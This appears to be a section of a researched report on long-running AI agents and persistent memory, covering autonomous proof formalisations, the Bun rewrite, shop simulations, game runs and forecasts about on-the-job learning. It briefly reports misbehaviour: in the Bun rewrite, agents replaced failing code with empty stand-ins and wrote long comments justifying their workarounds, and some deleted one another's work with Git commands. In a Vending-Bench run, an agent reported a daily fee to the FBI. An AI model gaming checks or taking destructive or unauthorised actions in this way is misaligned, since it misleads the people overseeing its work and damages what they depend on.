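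Language models also tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so a context full of failed commands and hasty patches can make another hasty patch more likely. Suppose an agent starts with a 0.1% chance of error per step, and each uncorrected error adds half a percentage point. Its chance of making at least one error in the next 100 steps is 10% at the start, 45% after one uncorrected error and 67% after two. According to Zhao's analysis, METR's curve could look the same even if agents become less reliable in this way as they go on.

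So the order of repairs matters. Under the rule in Choi's plan, the agent would have to correct the pence before writing the basket, if one of the tests compared a price with the real one. The harness can also remove failed attempts from the context once the agent has learned what it needs from them, or start a new session with only the plan and the working files.

Compaction can help by leaving twenty failed attempts out of the summary, which gives the model a cleaner start. But it can also hurt by recording a guess, such as "prices are in pounds", as a fact and removing the evidence that could have exposed the guess. A restarted agent should therefore check the important claims in its notes against the database, the calendar or the user before building on them.

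### Codex's Persistent mode

All of these methods keep an agent going until it finishes a task. In August 2026, Wired found code for a more open-ended "Persistent mode" in the public files of Codex, according to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*. In this mode, the agent would keep working until the user put it to sleep. Related code, called "Proactivity", appeared to let the agent create follow-up tasks for itself.

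The name suggests a program that never stops. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, a blog post from September that goes through the instructions OpenAI wrote for the model, describes a loop of short visits instead. Suppose a user asks Codex to repair a faulty test. The agent makes the repair and sends it to a server, where the project's full set of tests takes ten minutes to run. Before it goes to sleep, it writes down four things:

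- **Goal:** confirm that the repair works on the server.
- **Status:** the tests have started.
- **Completion criteria:** every test passes.
- **Next check:** in two minutes.

When the agent wakes, it reads this note and looks at the server. If the tests are still running, it goes back to sleep. If one has failed, it reads the log and works out whether its repair caused the failure. If all have passed, it tells the user. The note has to contain everything the agent needs, because the agent's context may have been cleared while it slept.

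While work is active, the agent wakes every one to three minutes, which would be 480 to 1,440 times in a full day. It is instructed to wait longer when little is changing, to use any existing notification instead of checking repeatedly, and not to send a message just because it has woken up. Running longer gives it no new permissions, so if it notices two similar faults in the same file, it has to ask before repairing them.

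Other background agents leave more of these decisions to people or to fixed rules:

| Arrangement | Who decides when to run | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task, such as Codex Automations | The user | The user |
| Run towards a goal, such as the /goal command in Codex | The agent, until it meets the goal | The user, by defining the goal |
| Automatic memory consolidation in Claude Code | A fixed rule: every 24 hours, after five sessions | The developer |
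| Persistent mode | The agent | The agent, within the user's permissions |

The last arrangement depends most on prediction, since the agent has to judge which follow-up work the user would want. Models are not yet good at the simpler judgement of whether to step in and help. The blog post cites ProAgentBench, a test based on more than 28,000 real events, in which the best model got this right 64.4% of the time.

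OpenAI had not released Persistent mode by 3 September 2026. The option was visible in the code, but requests to OpenAI's servers marked it as disabled, and a spokesperson said the company had no plans to launch it soon.

The design suits jobs that need a minute of work and then ten minutes of waiting, with a clear sign of completion. It suits drafting a design or a proposal less well, because the next step depends on what a person thinks of the last one. Monitoring has no natural end, and the instructions forbid the agent to stop such a task on its own. An agent watching for a cheaper flight to Singapore would therefore keep waking and using computing power until the user remembered to switch it off.

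## What have agents done when left to run for days or months?

In 2026, teams of agents finished three very large projects, each in less than a month. They wrote computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, and translated a program of more than half a million lines into another programming language. In all three projects, software could check each piece of work soon after an agent produced it. Agents have a more mixed record in shops, games and offices, where feedback is slower or depends on somebody's opinion.

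### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising the proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check the logic. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes a mathematician with a five-year grant to do this.

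In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they used a general-purpose research model and wrote 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens of output. Anthropic's day-by-day account, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, says that people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who started the project, occasionally set priorities, for example by telling the agents that one topic sounded important.

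The first attempts failed after some early success, when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had built. DAPLab (2026), the lab behind it, describes the main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent can split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents can look up on the platform which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can find and reuse earlier results. An agent whose context has just been compacted can look up what to do next without remembering the project's history.

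This is the closest thing to a control in any of the long runs, since agents attempted the same theorem with and without a shared record of progress. The comparison isn't clean, because Prove2Me also made Lean run faster and the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it doesn't show when an agent is trying to prove something false. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning about a family of functions. The second agent checked the point and dropped its planned approach.

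The agents were bad at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, would take "1–3 weeks". At about 3:30 that afternoon, they revised this to days to a week. They finished at 9:40 that evening. They had four days of their own results to go on when they made these estimates, but that record wasn't enough by itself to produce a good forecast.

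Anthropic researchers also used the method on a small scale, formalising Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days with three personal Claude subscriptions. The agents collaborated entirely through Prove2Me.

### The same theorem in 29 hours

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long as the first team's. No researcher steered them, and they didn't have Prove2Me. Their memory consisted of a Git repository, which stores every version of every file, and a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. One agent led the other 999, and the harness sent it 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained.

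The second run took much less time than the first, but it may have used more total agent time. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours add up to 28,700 agent-hours. If "dozens" in the first run meant 50, that run totaled about 13,200 agent-hours.

Anthropic also gave the second team 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. This record helped the later work, but we can't tell how much it contributed, because the second team also had a newer model and many more agents.

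The main problem before this run was hardware. When the researchers put 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The researchers solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine.

Both successful teams had a clear structure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, with a defined request and a defined answer, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with no hierarchy. Proving a mathematical lemma is an ideal request because both sides know exactly what counts as an answer.

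### The longest proof in mathematics

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The theorem is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

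People did more here than in the Fermat runs. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, and the team gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof. Part of the difficulty was in the published mathematics. Most of the errors the project exposed were minor, such as misprints, but 34 required a noteworthy departure from the published argument. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where an agent that simply trusted its sources would have got stuck. The finished proof takes a different route there.

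A team led from Tsinghua University had been working towards the same goal for longer. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the team's system, FormaTheoria, formalised four major theorems from the classification between January and August 2026, in about 994,000 lines of code. Its longest run lasted 9.17 days and went through hundreds of compactions. The system kept track of its work with a "proof map", which broke large goals into smaller ones and recorded failed routes so that agents wouldn't try them again. When it found something doubtful in a source, it stopped and passed the question to a person.

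The longest chain of dependencies among FormaTheoria's statements is 458 layers deep. If each layer had a 1% chance of containing an undetected error, the whole chain would have only a 1% chance of being sound. Lean makes such depth possible because an agent can rely on a proved statement without checking it again.

In September, a member of the Tsinghua team said that a complete formal classification was still a huge distance away, but Axiom released one within two months.

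### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs and tests JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that this would have taken a small team of engineers a year. Up to 64 agents at a time, running an early version of Claude Fable 5, did it in 11 days while Sumner supervised. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

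He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a file called PORTING.md. Agents then went through the whole program and recorded in a second file how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Every later agent worked from these two files, so none had to know about the original conversation.

Each piece of code had one agent to write it, at least two others to look for reasons it was wrong, and another to apply the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, so it couldn't lead them to accept the writer's assumptions. In one case they caught code that looked fine and compiled, but would have released the same memory twice.

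Things still went wrong, often quickly:

- Two minutes into the main run, agents sharing a folder began using Git commands that set aside or deleted one another's unfinished work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands.
- When he told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments explaining why their workarounds were acceptable. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours the problem stopped.
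- The test suite opened thousands of processes and filled the disk, and the machine crashed several times.

Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on Zig. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The tests later passed on all six platforms. Anthropic began shipping the new version inside Claude Code in June, and Sumner says that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that hadn't yet been released publicly, which supports the claim that the new version had shipped.

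### Running a shop

A shop owner has to keep making reasonable decisions about stock and prices, with no final test to pass, and may not find out for weeks which ones were mistakes.

In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs introduced *Vending-Bench*, a simulated vending machine business. An agent starts with $500, emails suppliers, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. It can keep notes and search them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried the same simulation. But its results varied greatly from run to run. In one run, the agent misread its delivery schedule, decided to close the business, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

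The agents tended to misread a situation and then build on the mistake. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up.

*Vending-Bench 2*, from November 2025, simulates a full year of trading. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. Both models are older than those in the Fermat and Bun runs, so current agents would probably earn more.

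In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Claude kept notes on the shop's finances because the full history wouldn't fit in its context. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

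Most of the failures were errors of judgement. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and customers talked it into discounts. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

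A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. The shop used newer Claude models and better records of customers and stock, and the agent had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it shared the first agent's weakness and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

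### Open-ended projects and games

The non-profit Sage started the AI Village in April 2025. It gives several agents a computer each and a shared chat, and lets the public watch. The agents write their own memories. In the first month, four of them raised about $2,000 for charity, working a few hours a day. They later organised an event in a San Francisco park, which 23 people attended. Spectators could offer advice in the early months, so the agents weren't entirely on their own. The agents lost a lot of time to ordinary websites and to tasks such as sharing a document.

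Computer games allow much longer runs without risk to the public. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes an independent developer's run of the model on *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game for children. The model finished the game after 813 hours, or about 34 days, and a second attempt with an improved harness took 406.5 hours. The harness regularly summarised the history. Sometimes a false belief about the game got into the summary or the list of goals, and the agent then spent a long time pursuing something impossible. Once its context had grown well past 100,000 tokens, it also tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. Both problems came from the agent's record of its past, as with the outdated memories in earlier sections.

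Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. This improvement came from newer models rather than from one agent getting better as it played.

Some projects rely on a person's judgement every day. *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents* (Corwin, 2026) describes a hobby project in which agents on several computers build a game around the clock. They complete about eight sets of changes a day. Software can check that the game works, but Corwin plays it for an hour each night to decide whether it is fun.

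### Ordinary office work

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In an early attempt in February, a model failed every task that researcher Anson Ho gave it. By October, Epoch had built a set of 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models had to find the relevant background and use tools, and that Epoch judged their work by the standards it applies to people.

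Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six models, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. This doesn't mean that 65% of their work was ready to use, since an article could meet two-thirds of the requirements and still need an editor to rewrite it if its main chart was misleading.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard for an employee.

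These tasks are far shorter than the Fermat project, yet the same family of models did much worse on them. One likely reason is that the model gets no feedback partway through when a research plan is dull or a graphic is confusing. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reaches a similar view after trying the model on many kinds of work. He thinks it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but says the gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

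The best model did better in a simulated office. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents handle changing duties over a nine-hour day while following an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. Small differences in reliability on each duty could produce gaps this large. If a day consisted of ten independent duties, a model would need to succeed at each one 96.4% of the time to complete 69.6% of days, and 85% of the time to complete 20%.

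### Memory, feedback or judgement?

| Run | Memory | Feedback | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, 11 days | Graph of statements and proofs | Lean, at every step | Memory, until the agents had the graph |
| Finite simple groups, 24 days | Blueprint and proved statements | Lean, at every step | Errors in the published proof |
| Bun, 11 days | Two written guides and the code | Compiler and tests | Coordination and shortcuts |
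| Anthropic's shop, about a month | The agent's own notes | Sales and bank balance | Judgement about prices |
| *Pokémon Blue*, 813 hours | Repeated summaries | Progress in the game | False beliefs in the summaries |

Memory was decisive in the first Fermat run, but that memory was very different from an assistant's notes about a user. Lean had checked every proof in it, and a proved theorem never goes out of date. No program can check the shop's notes, and a note that a customer wants metal cubes may be out of date within a month.

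Feedback seems to explain more of the difference between the successes and the failures. The Bun agents took shortcuts, just as the shop agent gave away discounts, but tests and reviewers exposed the shortcuts within hours. The shop agent's falling balance was also feedback, but it didn't show which of the agent's many small decisions was the bad one.

A weakness of the comparison is that the shop ran on a 2025 model and the proofs came from 2026 models, so some of the gap is due to progress in AI. Epoch's trial is the best evidence that progress doesn't explain all of the gap, because it used the newest models and they still fell short.

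### Did any agent improve with time?

The Fermat team got faster, proving its first 10,000 theorems in a little over five days and about 20,000 more in the remaining five or six. The agents' weights didn't change during the run, so any improvement must have come from what they had stored. A growing library of results makes later proofs easier, which is a benefit of persistent state. But the later theorems may also have been shorter or easier to divide among agents.

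FormaTheoria's record of failed routes is a more direct way to learn from experience, though Han's account includes no comparison with a version that lacked it. In the Bun project, the agents stopped making particular mistakes because Sumner noticed them and changed the instructions. The shop similarly improved between its two phases because of newer models and procedures that people had designed. During the first phase, the agent recognised its mistake about discounts but then repeated it.

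In the long runs, agents built on their stored results and people improved the agents' instructions. The runs offer little evidence that an agent gets better at its job by doing it for longer, which is the last step in the argument for persistent memory. A shop would be a good place to test this. Researchers could have two identical agents each run a shop for six months, clear one agent's notes at the end of each month, and check whether the agent that kept its notes earned more in the sixth month than in the first.

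## What could an assistant do with memory and no time limit?

People who expect a lot from persistent memory usually imagine an assistant that stays in the same job for years, which the runs in the previous section didn't include. Such an assistant would need five abilities, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Getting better at a job

After about two years on the job, a bookkeeper knows which client disputes every invoice and which receipts always go missing. An agent could learn this too by doing the work, seeing how it turned out and storing a lesson for next time. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel argued that written lessons are a poor substitute for practice. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing the next one a page of instructions, which wouldn't teach anyone to play.

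*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured how much experience helps an agent whose weights stay fixed. The agent gets 200 puzzles of 25 kinds, and in each one it has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. Each kind comes up eight times, with long gaps and always with a new grid, so the agent can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. The penalty is one point for each wrong answer, one for each example, and 16 for each puzzle the agent never solves.

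The researchers then freeze the agent and give it new puzzles, some of kinds it has met and some of kinds it hasn't. They compare its average cost U with U₀, the cost when they wipe the same agent's memory before every puzzle:

share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

If the wiped agent spends 8 points per puzzle and the other spends 6, experience has saved 25%.

| Model and what it kept | Saved on kinds it had met | Saved on new kinds |
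|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes of its own choosing | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, every example it had paid for | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, one tested program per kind, on instruction | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

The 12% and the 7% are both within the margin of error, so an agent that chose its own notes saved less than a simple loop that stored every example. Explicit instructions about what to store made a very large difference, but only on familiar kinds of puzzle. Only changing the weights clearly helped on new kinds, and Qwen did that by learning to imitate GLM's moves. Most workplaces couldn't supply such a teacher.

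The models in the table are small, but stronger ones can also keep the wrong things. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent, examines the *Continual-ARC* runs with GPT-6 Luna in detail. One harness loaded its stored skills on practically every returning puzzle but saved nothing, because the skills contained only general advice. When the researchers told this harness and two others to keep one tested program for each kind of puzzle, the three saved 62% to 72% on familiar kinds.

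According to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Newer models seem to be better at this. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports how several Claude models played *Pokémon Red*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps, spent much of its effort searching them and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules, and won four. Fable 5 is also better at the game, so we can't credit the whole difference to its notes.

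An agent has much more to learn in an office. A Korean summary of Anthropic's work, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), describes a test with 25 questions about company documents. Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a search tool and a set of linked notes on the documents, and 53% with search alone. The gap could be due to chance because the test had so few questions.

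Agents lack the part of experience that carries over to work they haven't seen before. Engram, a company that trains a separate model for each team, is betting that this part has to go into the model's weights. Its co-founder Dan Biderman says in Training Data's *Memory and Continual Learning* that sticky notes are valuable, but that a person also comes back to work the next day with a new intuition about where to look. Engram has a commercial interest in this claim, and the interview offers examples rather than a controlled comparison.

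### Starting work unasked

An assistant that predicts a need can prepare for it before anyone asks. Whether it should depends on how likely it is to be right, and on what a mistake costs. If useful help saves b minutes, unwanted help wastes c minutes, and p is the probability that the user wants it, the assistant should go ahead when

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a draft email saves the user 20 minutes if she wants it and takes her two minutes to read and delete if she doesn't. The assistant should write the draft if p, the probability that she wants it, is above 9%. Sending the email without asking might save her another five minutes, but she might spend two hours apologizing if it was a mistake. The assistant should therefore send it without asking only if p is above 96%.

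LongNAP's most confident predictions of phone use were right about one time in four. An assistant that predicted needs equally well would meet the first threshold but not the second.

Most working examples start from a fixed trigger. A sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an agent that starts work whenever Patel's editor posts a rough cut of an interview. The agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. Nobody has to ask each time, but the posted file makes the need obvious. OpenAI's unreleased Persistent mode for Codex would let the agent choose more for itself.

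Knowing what the user would want in a new situation is harder. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes an assistant that tries to emulate its user's values and preferences, partly by asking her well-chosen questions. Questions would help the assistant learn the reasons for her habits. A record may show that she always pays a supplier on the last possible day, but she would have to explain whether she is short of cash or forgets.

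### Carrying a project through delays and changes

To keep a project going for months, an agent has to store what it has promised, what it is waiting for, what should prompt it to revisit the work, and the reasons for earlier decisions. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement the two had worked hard on, because compacting the conversation had removed the explanation for it.

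Agents can already sustain long tasks when the rules stay the same. According to 杨, Claude Opus 5.5 finished *Pokémon Red* using a short set of notes that it kept revising. In another run, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building and kept walking in circles as a result. A "dream", Anthropic's background process for consolidating memory, compared the note with the session log and corrected it, and Claude then got through that part of the game.

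*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that condensed 2,416 memory entries to 106. It had guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and treated it as a fact from then on. A later version kept its beliefs about the game as short programs. Because the original log still existed, the agent could run each program on the recorded history, and a mismatch showed that the belief needed correcting.

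Most of a business project can't be written as a program in this way. When the plan changes, the agent has to find everything that depended on the old plan, and in one test mentioned earlier, memory systems did this only 3% of the time. No one has yet published a run in which an agent worked for months on a project while people kept changing their minds.

### Learning from results that take months

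A shop that raises its prices in March may not know until autumn whether it has lost customers. To learn from the result, an assistant has to record at the time of the decision what it expects and why, which alternatives it rejected, and when to check. Without that note, it would have a sales figure in October but no way to connect it with the decision. It also needs some idea of what sales would have been at the old prices, since they might have fallen anyway.

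This is the least tested of the five abilities. In *Continual-ARC*, the agent learns whether its last answer was right before it decides what to store. 杨 reports that Claude Opus 5 was the first Claude model to complete the whole process of learning from its mistakes on the database task in *Continual Learning Bench*, writing down rules it had checked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written only untested guesses. But a database query returns its result immediately, so the agent could check a rule within the same session.

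### Sharing what one copy learned

A human bookkeeper can teach what they learn to a few colleagues, but an AI company could pass one copy's lesson to every other copy, either by adding it to shared notes or by training the next version of the model on it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) relays the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a central "hive mind" model.

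Sharing is most valuable for rare problems. Suppose a certain tax problem comes up in one small firm in 500 each year. An assistant working for a single firm will probably never see it. If copies work for 1,000 firms, there is an 86% chance that at least one sees the problem within a year. With 2,000 firms, the chance is 98%, so the second thousand adds much less than the first. Patel expects the same pattern in jobs generally, and doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see much that the others had missed.

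The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem already shared their results, though only within one project. *Continual-ARC* also tested a single learner serving one, two or four users, each with different puzzles. The learner that changed its weights did better on new kinds of puzzle when it had more users, because its training was more varied.

Pooled lessons still leave out much of what an employee knows. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that monthly retraining on users' sessions would improve a model's general understanding of the world, but wouldn't teach it the current state of a particular job. The model might learn more about late payment in general, but not that the hotel paid this morning. Firms may also refuse to let a provider train on their accounts. Jessy Lin, Engram's other founder, points out that people can want a model to learn conflicting things, because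 two companies may want the same task done differently.

### A year with a small firm

Suppose the owner of a four-person joinery workshop gives an assistant access to her accounts and email. It can draft messages and schedule payments, but she has to approve both.

| Time | What happens | Ability involved | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | The owner corrects 30 of the first 200 expense entries, but only 6 of the last 200 | Learning the job | She explains that some timber was for a trade stand, and the assistant files all timber under advertising |
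| March | The assistant foresees a shortage of cash and drafts a reminder to a hotel that owes £9,000 | Unasked work | She has agreed to a later date by phone, and the assistant has no record of the call |
| April to September | The firm tries a 2% discount for early payment | Learning from slow results | The assistant measures the wrong outcome |
| May to August | She waits six weeks for a loan to buy a van, then leases one instead | Carrying a project | The assistant changes the plan but leaves the deposit scheduled |
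| October | The bank changes its statement format, and copies at other firms have already worked out how to read it | Sharing | The same update brings a rule about slow winters that suits restaurants but not joiners |

The March forecast is simple arithmetic. The firm starts April with £15,000, expects £16,000 to come in, including £9,000 from the hotel, and has to pay out £24,000. If the hotel pays on time, the firm ends the month with £7,000. If not, it is £2,000 short. The hotel has paid late on five of its last six invoices, so a shortage is likely, and drafting a reminder takes almost no effort.

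The assistant offers the discount to 12 customers chosen at random and not to 12 others. By September the first group has paid after 14 days on average and the second after 33. But the discount cost £1,200 on £60,000 of invoices, and having the money 19 days earlier saved only about £250 in interest on an 8% overdraft. If the assistant stored only that discounts get customers to pay sooner, the memory would be accurate, but acting on it would lose money.

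Corrections may have fallen from 30 to 6 because the assistant learned, because the provider replaced the model in April, or because the later expenses were easier. The owner could find out by giving the last 200 entries to the same model without its notes. The notes made the difference if she has to correct 28 of them, but did very little if she has to correct only 7.

In June 2025, Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's year-end taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as well as a person does.

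### How much would these abilities matter?

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Seth Herd argues that memory would make agents far more employable. Herd, who has studied human memory, compares today's agents to people with a rare kind of brain damage who keep their old knowledge but can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office tasks from written instructions. But almost every job has details that the instructions leave out, and even someone doing data entry improves by noticing which errors recur.

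Memory would also let an agent reuse a solution instead of working it out again and risking failure each time. Long projects need a record of which parts are finished and which depend on others. Herd suspects that the tasks in METR's measurements happen not to need much memory.

Herd expected this to come soon because usable forms of retrieval, summaries and further training already existed. In April 2025 he thought the main obstacle was agents' limited ability to manage their own memory, and the *Pokémon* results suggest that they have begun to improve. He is less definite about the size of the effect, which he says could range from minor to opening up new areas of work. His essay is mainly about how memory could change what an agent values, the subject of the next section.

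Patel gave the lack of learning even more weight. He hired people for work that models could technically do, because a person would gradually learn his preferences. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar jobs to disappear if AI progress stopped in June 2025. That December he estimated human-level learning on the job might take another 5 to 10 years. He also thought it very implausible that automated researchers would solve the problem first, since they would lack a child's basic learning abilities.

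Eleven months later he dropped that last argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, where models solved famous problems without first learning to ask deep questions of their own. Patel thinks this kind of ability is even more useful in AI research, because an AI company mostly wants a method that measurably improves its models, whereas a mathematician wants to understand why something is true. He also cites Anthropic's own measure, by which Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

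Patel still considers the lack of memory an important obstacle. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now expects the obstacle to fall sooner, because he thinks automated researchers will remove it.

Others had made that argument to him in 2025. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to his June essay that automated research would probably bring flexible learning by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied, thought that other weaknesses, such as being a poor agent or getting confused, were holding AI back on most useful tasks.

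In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI research can speed itself up so much. He questions whether better AI could keep getting far more out of a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data, with each gain leading to the next. He gives about a 20% chance to an explosion of progress before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and a colleague had the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", so his forecast has probably moved earlier too, although the two dates may not refer to the same thing.

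If Erdil is right, assistants may not get better at learning on the job until there are more chips and more data from real work. But his argument is about the speed of research in general, and he could accept everything Herd says about the value of memory.

### Is slow feedback the real bottleneck?

A different objection is that memory can't help an agent learn from results it hasn't received. A coding agent that runs its tests every five minutes gets 96 results in an eight-hour day. A firm that changes its prices once a quarter gets four results in a year, and each is hard to interpret. In some fields the wait is far longer. In a 2026 interview, Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed conceptual breakthroughs whose value may take a century to become clear.

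Slow results also delay training. Patel pointed out in 2025 that if a task takes an AI two hours, nobody can tell whether it did the task correctly until two hours have passed. METR's finding that models design poor tests of AI ability is consistent with this point, because nobody can quickly check whether a test is good.

If a thousand firms shared their pricing results, an assistant would have 4,000 a year instead of four, but the first would still take three months to arrive, and the average result might not apply to this firm. An assistant could also use early signs, such as how many customers ask for a quote after the price rise, if those signs turn out to predict sales.

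The objection doesn't make memory less important. Results that come back within minutes are in the same context window as the decision, but if they take six months, the agent can learn from them only if it kept a record. The previous section's comparison of long runs suggests that fast, reliable feedback currently makes the larger difference. Greenblatt's reply to Patel divides the problem differently, into judging one's own work reliably and learning a lot from each result. He says AI is worse than people at both but improving.

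### What would separate these views?

A longer version of the shop experiment suggested at the end of the previous section could separate most of them. It would run for a year with the same weights and harness. The researchers would also vary the delay, so that some copies learned their results the next day and others after three months. Each month, every copy would do some familiar tasks and some new ones.

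If Herd is right, the lead of the copy that keeps its notes should grow the longer it works. If the lead stops growing after a few weeks, or appears only on familiar tasks, Patel's saxophone argument looks more plausible, and the next step would be to train the weights on the same experience. If notes help when results arrive the next day but not when they take three months, slow feedback is the limiting factor.

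*Continual-ARC* covers the part of this test where results are immediate, across 200 puzzles instead of a year. Good notes clearly helped with familiar puzzles, but no set of notes clearly helped with new ones. These results fit what Patel said in 2025 better than they fit the idea of an employee who keeps improving, though familiarity may help more in office work than in puzzles.

To decide between Patel's present view and Erdil's, we would have to see whether AI research keeps speeding up even when computing power doesn't grow. No test of one agent in one job can show that. Patel says METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of its use of AI. Erdil doubts whether such gains can continue for many rounds on the same chips and data. If AI takes over most of the research at a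 leading company by 2028, and the company's models still can't learn Patel's taste in video editing a year later, Patel will have been wrong about what automated research can fix.

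## What goes wrong when memory lasts and the agent keeps acting?

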